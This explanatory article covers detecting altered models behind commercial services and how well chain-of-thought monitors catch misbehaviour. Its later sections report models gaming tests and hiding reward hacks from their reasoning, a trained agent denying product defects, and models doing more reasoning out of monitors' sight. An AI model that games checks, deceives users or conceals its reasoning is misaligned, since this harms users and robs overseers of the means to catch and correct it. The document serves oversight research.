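For Gemma with 8-bit weights, the hit rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate. Gemma might be hard to monitor, or 8-bit storage might change its behaviour very little, in which case failing to detect the change would do the customer little harm. Gao and colleagues note that the choice of model affects both the baseline and the effect of the alteration. The hit rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

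Gao and colleagues also tested whether changes are harder to detect in creative tasks, whose answers vary more, than in constrained ones, as they would be if variability always hid change. They expected this pattern but did not find it. The test detected 4-bit weights every time with both programming problems and open-ended chat, and detected the watermark 99% of the time with programming and 89% with chat. However, these rates are so close to the maximum that they could hide a moderate effect, and the researchers used task type as a stand-in for entropy.

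The choice of prompts made a much bigger difference. The test detected 8-bit weights 11% of the time when the prompts were passages from English Wikipedia, and every time when they were French or Spanish passages. Using more prompts also helped, provided the number of answers grew in proportion.

Tests that look for exact repeats improved only slightly as answers grew from one token to five, then lost most of their power as answers got longer still, because two long answers are almost never identical. The position-matching test kept much more of its power. A system that gives short answers can therefore be easier to test with a crude monitor than one that gives long answers. The best possible monitor would do at least as well with the longer text, though, because by the chain rule a longer answer contains at least as much evidence as its own first few words.

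Training a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on others. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples with a very small learning rate. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change on Wikipedia passages more than half the time. The agent imagined earlier, which acquires one new response and otherwise behaves exactly as before, may therefore be hard to produce by ordinary training.

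In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) for four Llama models, and 11 did not match the weights that Meta had released. Every endpoint from one provider, Perplexity, failed the test. In three sample continuations of one passage, the Perplexity version named the same publisher and year each time, while the trusted copy's answers varied. Perplexity appeared to be running a version of the model with less varied output. In simulations, the test always detected when the temperature had been halved, which also makes answers more uniform.

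Passing the test is weaker evidence that two models are the same than failing it is that they differ. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial "shadow" services that claim to resell well-known models, and cautions that the test compares only the samples it receives. A service could match the genuine model on those prompts and differ on others.

### Different models with similar answers

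Gao and colleagues also tried to tell 13 models apart. With 250 answers from each model, the test distinguished every pair they compared from different families, and failed only for some pairs of Llama models. Models from one family resembled each other more than models of the same size did, which suggests that training data matters more than scale.

Readers of open-ended answers may get the opposite impression. For the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. The study found that individual models often repeated themselves on open questions and that different models often produced the same ideas.

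These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Jiang and colleagues compared meanings, while Gao and colleagues' test compares exact characters. Two models can express the same idea in consistently different words. Sample size also matters, because if a single answer separated two models with a d′ of only 0.2, then 250 independent answers would separate them with a d′ of about 3.2.

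The convergence mainly affects an investigator who has one unsigned answer. It could also matter to an operator who uses a shared baseline, because one system could replace another without changing the content of the answers much.

### Finding a question the model is unsure about

A customer who wants to check a service every hour needs a cheaper test than one that compares hundreds of long answers. Chauvin and colleagues looked for questions on which a single token would be as informative as possible. Their signal-to-noise ratio for a small change is

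SNR² = (1/τ²) *h*ᵀ*J*ᵀΣ*Jh*.

Here *h* is the direction of the change in the model's parameters, and *J* describes how each token's score responds to each parameter, so *Jh* lists the changes in the scores. Σ is the covariance matrix of the output, and τ is the temperature. The part after 1/τ² equals the variance of the score changes, weighted by each token's probability, so the SNR is the standard deviation of those changes divided by the temperature.

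The variance is zero if the model gives all its probability to one token, or if the change raises the scores of all the likely tokens equally. The equivalent of d′ is the size of the change multiplied by the SNR and by the square root of the number of queries.

Lowering the temperature has two opposing effects on the SNR. It makes the model's choice more certain, which shrinks the variance, but it also strengthens the effect of dividing by τ². Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the SNR falls to zero if a single answer has the top score, but grows without limit for almost every direction of change if two or more answers tie for it.

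The table shows this for a choice between two tokens when a change to the model widens the gap between their scores by 0.1. Each entry is the approximate number of queries needed to cut misses to 1%, using the earlier rule of thumb.

| Temperature | Scores 1 unit apart | Scores tied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 3,700 |
| 0.1 | 280,000 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 2 billion | 11 |

The choice of question hardly affects detection at a temperature of 1, but at 0.05 it determines whether the change is obvious or practically invisible. A system that gives the same answer to nearly every question may still have a few questions on which two answers are about equally likely. A tester who asks those can detect changes that no realistic number of ordinary questions would reveal.

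Chauvin and colleagues found many prompts for which a language model's top-scoring next tokens are exactly tied, and they call these prompts border inputs. Such ties should almost never happen between real numbers, and the researchers attribute them to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and to small random differences between runs on the same hardware. To find border inputs, the tester sends very short prompts, usually a single token, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps any prompt that produces more than one answer. Of the 20,000 prompts tested on each model, between 105 and 1,182 qualified.

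The simplest test then compares the set of answers a prompt produced earlier with the set it produces now. Suppose a prompt used to produce two answers equally often. A small change to the model usually breaks this tie, leaving only one answer. If the tie were intact, ten new queries would all give the same answer only 0.2% of the time, so ten identical answers are strong evidence of a change. Three queries would agree 25% of the time, which is too often for a test on one prompt. The test is also less reliable if one answer was already more common. If the old answers came up 90% and 10% of the time, ten new queries would all agree about 35% of the time even if the model had not changed.

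In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts with three new queries each and averaged the differences. Spreading queries over several prompts worked better than concentrating them, just as Eder could identify authors better from scattered words than from continuous passages.

The method was tested on nine open-weight models that had been altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, it reached an AUROC of 0.90. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The claim that the new method costs about one-thirtieth as much as earlier methods that see only text is based on this comparison. The new method also detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. A method that uses token probabilities did slightly better, but many services do not reveal them.

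### A trial on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. All the endpoints tested were relatively cheap, so the share could differ for the most expensive models.

A border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model. When two providers served the same model, the odds were about 2.4 times higher. The tester therefore has to look for border inputs in each system separately.

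The search failed on two endpoints for a different reason. These endpoints generated hidden reasoning before their answers, so the tester never saw the first token, which the cheap test relied on. A longer record of the visible answers might still have revealed a change.

The continuous monitoring trial was earlier and smaller, covering 53 endpoints with daily checks for 23 days. It found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Two others may have been replacements of a DeepSeek model. The trial shows that the method is practical, but it doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody outside the companies knows what changed in the remaining cases or how many changes the test missed.

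The method detects changes in the model or the machinery around it, which is a narrower task than most monitors of AI agents have. An agent that misbehaves because it meets an unusual situation may be running the same model as before, so its responses to border inputs would look normal. A monitor that reads the agent's ordinary work also cannot choose the questions the agent receives. An operator can add test questions to that work, but they would reveal an altered model more readily than a rare bad decision by an unaltered one.

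### Why short or predictable text hides a watermark

A statistical watermark is a deliberate, slight change in how a model chooses words, which lets someone with a secret key recognise the text later. It is useful for separating blandness from terseness because its designers know exactly what signal they added.

In a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the program uses the preceding text and the key to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens before each choice. It then adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text contains about 50% green tokens and watermarked text contains more. For *T* tokens of which *G* are green, the detector calculates

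*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4),

the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce. With a cutoff of 4, about three in 100,000 ordinary texts would cause a false alarm.

The watermark acts on scores, so its effect depends on entropy, as with the two-option policy. With a bonus of 2 for green tokens, if the model is choosing among many equally good words, the share of green tokens rises from 50% to about 88%, and *z* reaches 4 on average after about 28 tokens. If one word has a probability of 99% at every step, the bonus rarely changes the choice, so the green share rises only to 51.8% and *z* takes about 13,000 tokens to reach 4 on average.

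Real text mixes passages that could be worded many ways, such as those in a story, with passages that allow few choices, such as a famous quotation or a standard legal clause. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a person and a machine asked to complete a well-known phrase will probably write the same words, so any detector has little evidence to tell them apart.

For a fixed share of green tokens, *z* also grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so doubling it takes four times as much text. Even if every token is green, *z* equals √*T*, so a text of fewer than 16 tokens cannot reach a cutoff of 4. The detector therefore cannot flag a terse system from any single answer that short, however freely the system chose its words.

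Pooling many short answers works badly for a bland system, because a hundred copies of the same reply have the same green tokens and add nothing to the evidence in the first copy. A terse system with varied answers does not have this problem, because each new answer provides new token choices.

Gao and colleagues found no clear sign that a watermark was easier to detect in open-ended text, but they tested without the watermark's key. Their test compared batches of marked and unmarked text, so the consistency of constrained answers could also help detection, as the position-matching example suggests.

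### Faults that evaluations missed

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems degraded its Claude models' answers. This is a useful real-world case because the company runs regular evaluations and has full access to its models, and the models had no incentive to conceal anything.

According to Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025), the longest of three faults lasted from 5 August to 4 September. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, and that the problems at first looked like normal variation in performance. The other two faults corrupted the choice of tokens. Each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to one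 cause.

Anthropic's published analysis gives two reasons why its own tests did not detect the problem. The company said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that the evaluations missed the degradation partly "because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In signal detection terms, noise widens the normal curve and recovery reduces the shift, so both lower d′.

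The routing fault would have been hard to detect in its early weeks. Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of 500 test items, and a fault lowers the pass rate by 20 percentage points on the requests it affects. Chance alone gives the overall score a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the score falls by 3.2 points, which is just about noticeable. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of the company's analysis, reports that the routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests. At that share, the score would fall by only 0.16 points, and the test would need about 200,000 items to detect the drop as clearly.

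Some of the symptoms were far more distinctive than a lower average, so a larger test of overall quality was probably not the best remedy. One fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Claude almost never does this otherwise, so a simple search for unexpected characters can find the fault in a small sample, however much the rest of the writing varies. According to the summary, Anthropic added such a check afterwards. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, since a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect requests sent to the wrong one.

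The routing fault also affected users unevenly. Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while most had none. Comparing servers with one another might have exposed the fault sooner than the overall average did. Lee and Xiang saw a similar benefit from splitting network traffic by machine. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On this evidence, much of the difficulty came from the choice of measurements and limited access, not from anything intrinsic to Claude.

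A similar episode occurred the following spring, despite better evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool in March and April 2026 to three product changes. The company again found it hard to distinguish the first reports from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. One change told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

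A 3% drop in a test score is hard to distinguish from changes with other causes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that differences in computing resources alone can change scores on a programming test by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. Repeating the test in one setup would not remove this variation, because the setup would affect every run. To detect a 3% change, an evaluator has to hold the setup fixed, or measure how much scores vary between setups and allow for it.

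## Whether short or bland reasoning text hides more

Anthropic limited its programming tool to 25 words between actions, which contributed to a 3% drop on one evaluation. Such a limit might also make the tool harder to monitor, depending on what the missing words would have contained. The chain of thought is the most useful text for many monitors because a model writes it before it acts.

### Why monitors read the chain of thought

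An agent's actions often don't reveal its purpose. An agent that edits a test file may be correcting a mistake in the test or making a broken program appear to work. If its chain of thought reads "the program still fails, so I'll remove this check", a monitor can tell which it is and may be able to stop the edit.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as an opportunity for AI safety, but warns that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better when they read the chain of thought than when they see only actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

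Models write useful reasoning partly because an ordinary LLM can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces its next token. To solve a problem that needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them in later tokens.

Training also matters. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a well-graded answer, favours reasoning that helps the model reach such an answer. If developers grade only the answer, training also doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good.

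### What short reasoning can mean

A model may write little because the task is easy, because it words its reasoning efficiently, or because it does some of the reasoning without writing it down. In the first two cases, the short text still includes every step the answer depends on. A monitor loses evidence only in the third case, and only if the answer depends on the unwritten steps.

Two checks can help tell these cases apart. One is whether a reader can get from the question to the answer using only the reasoning text. The other is whether the model still succeeds when the developer makes it answer without writing any reasoning.

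| Why the text is short | Reader can reach the answer from the text | Model succeeds without writing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient wording | Yes | Less often |
| Reasoning out of sight | No | Often |

If a reader cannot get the answer from the reasoning text, and the model cannot get it without writing that text, the model is probably using the text in a way the reader can't follow. This could happen if the model reasons in a language the reader doesn't know.

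As models improve, they may be able to do calculations internally that older models had to write out. The reader then sees a result without the steps that led to it, though the task is still hard for the reader.

Length also depends on task difficulty, which complicates comparisons between tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which studied models trained on problems with automatically checkable answers, found that harder tasks were consistently less monitorable. It also found that allowing longer texts during training could reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improved performance. If models write more about hard problems, long reasoning may be harder to monitor than short reasoning across tasks, even if longer text makes monitoring easier on any one task.

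### Scores for legibility and coverage

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to score reasoning text from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question can follow the text. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

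Their instructions to the LLM include several answers to a question about a right-angled triangle with sides of 3 and 4, where the task is to find the longest side:

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and shows the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the arithmetic only | 4 | 3 |
| States only that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the full reasoning in German, though the question was in English | 0 | 4 |

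A text that rambles or tries a wrong approach first can still score 4 on both if it includes the necessary steps and the reader can follow them. Length alone does not raise either score, and a short text scores lower on coverage only when it omits a necessary step.

To test the LLM's scoring, Emmons and colleagues damaged good chains of thought in known ways. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage score, often without much effect on legibility. Replacing words with nonsense lowered legibility.

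They then scored five models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and visual puzzles, and reported each average as a percentage of the maximum score. Coverage ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and legibility from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Emmons and colleagues regard most of the differences between models as negligible. All five models scored near the maximum, so their ranking is not very informative.

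The averages also don't show how the losses are distributed. Qwen3's coverage is 0.19 points below the maximum of 4. This could mean that 19% of its chains of thought lacked a minor step, or that about 5% contained none of the necessary reasoning, which would worry an operator much more.

Emmons and colleagues scored only correct answers to hard questions. They excluded easy questions because a model may effectively settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. They excluded wrong answers because a confused model may write poor reasoning without hiding anything. Both choices suit their purpose, but misconduct often takes little reasoning. An agent doesn't need a long calculation to delete a colleague's file, so good coverage on a difficult physics problem is weak evidence that the agent would write down its reasons for the deletion.

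The scores also describe models' default behaviour. Emmons and colleagues did not test deliberately evasive models, and they recommend separate stress tests for evasion. The scores don't measure whether the reasoning agrees with the answer either. A model can still score 4 if it reasons to the right answer, then argues for a different one, and then gives the right one as its final answer.

### A model that writes less

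Most LLMs write one token after another. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block until it becomes readable text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) compares it with Gemma 4, the model Google adapted it from. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought in every monitorability evaluation, so the comparison serves as a natural experiment on whether shorter reasoning is harder to monitor.

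DiffusionGemma also seemed likely to do more of its reasoning where people can't read it. Engels and colleagues calculated each model's opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of calculations it can carry out between points where a person can read its state. If nobody can read DiffusionGemma's intermediate drafts, its depth is up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times Gemma 4's 21,235. If people can read the drafts, its depth is only 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The larger figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

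Each draft consists of tokens and numerical vectors. People can't read the vectors directly, so Engels and colleagues restricted them to passing on only tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%. The restriction did not lower the model's scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text. The drafts therefore seem to be mostly early guesses at the final text.

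The researchers then tested monitorability with evaluations from OpenAI's suite. Some add a hint to a question, and the monitor has to tell from the response whether the hint influenced the model. Others use problems that can only be solved with one of a few known theorems, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model used one. The two models were similarly monitorable.

Engels and colleagues could not make the two models write equally long chains of thought. Longer chains are usually easier to monitor, so they expected DiffusionGemma's shorter ones to make it harder to monitor, if anything. The two models had similar results, which suggests that the missing text contained little that the monitor needed, although some other difference between the models could have offset the effect of length.

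The evidence is narrower than the headline result suggests. Only six of the 12 datasets allowed a comparison. In five of the others, at least one model barely reacted to the material the researchers added. In the sixth, which tests whether a model lies about having completed a task, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The monitor also read the final answers, so it did not rely on the chain of thought alone.

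Most responses were also long enough to fill several blocks. DiffusionGemma finishes each block before starting the next, so over a long response it works rather like an ordinary LLM. Engels and colleagues note that this may explain some of the similarity. They did not test DiffusionGemma's monitorability on reasoning that fits in a single block.

They also suspect that the model sometimes reasons in ways the final text does not show. In one example, they asked it to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some attempts the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms and then replaced it. The calculation required the 3, which does not appear in the final text, but a monitor with access to the drafts could see it.

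### When the text hardly varies

Information theory gives a precise answer to whether bland reasoning hides more. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought and *O* the output. The mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, given the prompt, is

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *H*(*O* | *X*) − *H*(*O* | *X*, *Z*),

where *H* is entropy. It measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces a monitor's uncertainty about the output. It cannot exceed the entropy of the chain of thought, so a model that writes exactly the same reasoning at every attempt at a task tells the monitor nothing that the prompt did not.

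Suppose a coding agent cheats in 10% of its attempts at one task. Before reading anything, a monitor has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a given attempt is honest. Three ways of writing would have these effects:

| What the agent writes | Entropy of the text | Information about cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence every time | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One sentence when honest, another when cheating | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
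| One of 1,000 sentences, at random | 10 bits | 0 bits |

The agent in the middle row writes short, bland text, yet that text removes all the monitor's uncertainty. The agent in the last row writes varied text that does not reduce that uncertainty. Entropy limits how much information the text can give the monitor, but the amount it actually gives depends on how closely the text is connected to what the agent does.

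*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that monitorability increased during training as the entropy of the models' responses decreased. The study suggests that the models had settled on a narrower set of reasoning patterns. This could make blander text easier to monitor if each remaining pattern reliably leads to a particular kind of answer. However, the correlation does not show that making a model blander would make it easier to monitor.

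*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that mutual information is also necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to succeed. The monitor may still fail, for example because it can't extract the information. A better monitor would help in that case, but if the information is missing, the difficulty is intrinsic for any monitor that sees only the prompt and the reasoning.

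### Training a model to write informative reasoning

The same group, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, then tried to increase this information by further training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), they rewarded models for chains of thought that made the models' outputs more predictable.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, and one output has a probability of 60% after its own chain of thought but 10% after each of the other three. Its average probability is 22.5%, so the reward is ln(60/22.5), or about 0.98, before an adjustment for the output's length. If the output were equally probable after all four chains of thought, the reward would be ln(1), which is zero.

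A model could in theory earn this reward by giving words private meanings. To discourage this, the method penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given text. It also concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so that the model can't do well just by improving those that are already clear. The training uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that they had trained to solve science questions with less reasoning. The training shortened its average chain of thought from 71 sentences to 24. An LLM judge's combined score for coverage and legibility fell only 8%, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, so most of the reduction in length seems to have come from more efficient wording.

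Training for informative reasoning then recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. The average chain of thought grew to 35 sentences. Recovery was smaller on other subjects, at 42% on a broad knowledge test and 24% on competition mathematics. In this experiment, rewarding the model for writing more was competitive with the new method, which suggests that some of the lost steps needed more words.

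Two other experiments started with models whose reasoning concealed misbehaviour. One model wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the other played a customer-support agent that denied product defects. The table shows each model before and after further training, along with a control model that received a reward for every additional token of reasoning.

| Model | Average reasoning, in tokens | Misbehaviour | Monitor's hit rate |
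|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before | 53 | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| Programming, rewarded for information | 237 | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| Programming, rewarded for length | 233 | 64.4% | 3.9% |
| Customer support, before | 124 | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| Customer support, rewarded for information | 122 | 24.5% | 93.1% |
| Customer support, rewarded for length | 374 | 15.8% | 38.8% |

The customer-support results separate the effect of length from that of information especially well. The monitor's hit rate more than doubled when the reasoning became more informative at the same length, but tripling the length did not improve it. In the programming experiment, the informative model and the length control wrote texts of about the same length, but the monitor caught nearly ten times as large a share of the informative model's cheating.

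A looser criterion does not explain the improvement. In the programming experiment, the false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, while d′ rose from about −0.3 to 1.4. The length control had a d′ of about 0.1. In customer support, the monitor's accuracy across all cases rose from 75.4% to 98.4%.

Each hit rate covers only the misbehaviour that remained after training. If training mostly removed the cases that were hardest to detect, the hit rate would rise even if the remaining cases were no clearer than before. The length control for customer support is less reliable than the other rows because the researchers excluded 216 of its 800 runs for failing to finish or being too long.

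Much of the benefit came from changes in behaviour. When Anwar and colleagues had the original model write programs from the trained model's reasoning, most of the improvement in correct programs remained. The training had shifted the model towards honest approaches it could already carry out, and the remaining cheating was easier to see.

The method also helped models that had not been degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the average chain of thought shrank from 482 to 429 tokens, but a monitor that read part of it became better at predicting whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75%. A detector that used the model's activations also improved.

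These experiments suggest that developers can change both how terse a model's reasoning is and how informative it is, and can to some extent change one without the other. Anwar and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how well the gains persist under further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

### A penalty that cleaned up the text

Training can also make reasoning less informative while making it look better. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly.

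Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

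If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, a set of tasks that produced 100 hacks at the start would produce 126 at the end. A monitor that flags every hack mentioned in the reasoning would catch 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so its alarms would fall by about a tenth. The hacks it missed would rise from 11 to 46.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, which comparing the start and end of a single run could not show.

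Adjusting the cutoff helps with a system that always looks harmless, but it will not catch a hack that leaves no trace in the reasoning. Google could still count the unmentioned hacks because they left signs in the solutions, so a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the solutions has a better chance of catching them.

Such pressure does not always have this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that in some earlier experiments models learned to obscure their reasoning, while in others it stayed legible. It proposes a framework for predicting which will happen. Emmons and colleagues nevertheless advise against using their legibility and coverage scores as a training objective, because a model could learn to raise the scores without becoming easier to monitor.

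### Reasoning without written steps

Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Engels and colleagues cite research by Ryan Greenblatt, which found that recent models increasingly combine several facts internally before producing any tokens. They also cite Dewi Gould and colleagues, who found that models can complete longer tasks than before without a chain of thought.

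OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improved with ordinary progress, as models became better at predicting text (lower perplexity), and that some changes in architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a different ability, controlling what the chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI similarly found that many of the properties on which monitorability depends are weakening.

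A model that scores high on a test of control over its chain of thought could write less revealing text, but measuring how often it does so requires watching its ordinary behaviour. According to Anwar and colleagues, Google found that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. Cheng points out that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant test did not exist.

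Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes safety documentation in which OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable. OpenAI adds that it regards monitoring as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on the model's alignment.

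This affects how to interpret the halving of flags from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's simulation. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of misbehaviour in the older model and 60% in the newer one, half as many flags would mean that misbehaviour had fallen by only a third.

Developers may eventually need other sources of evidence. *Loss of oversight*, which surveys expert opinion, reports that some products already use simple detectors that read a model's activations, but that more advanced techniques are not yet mature enough for broad use where safety is critical. Many of the experts thought that training models to be more forthcoming could become a central part of oversight if developers put enough effort into it. It is still uncertain whether such training would carry over to new situations.
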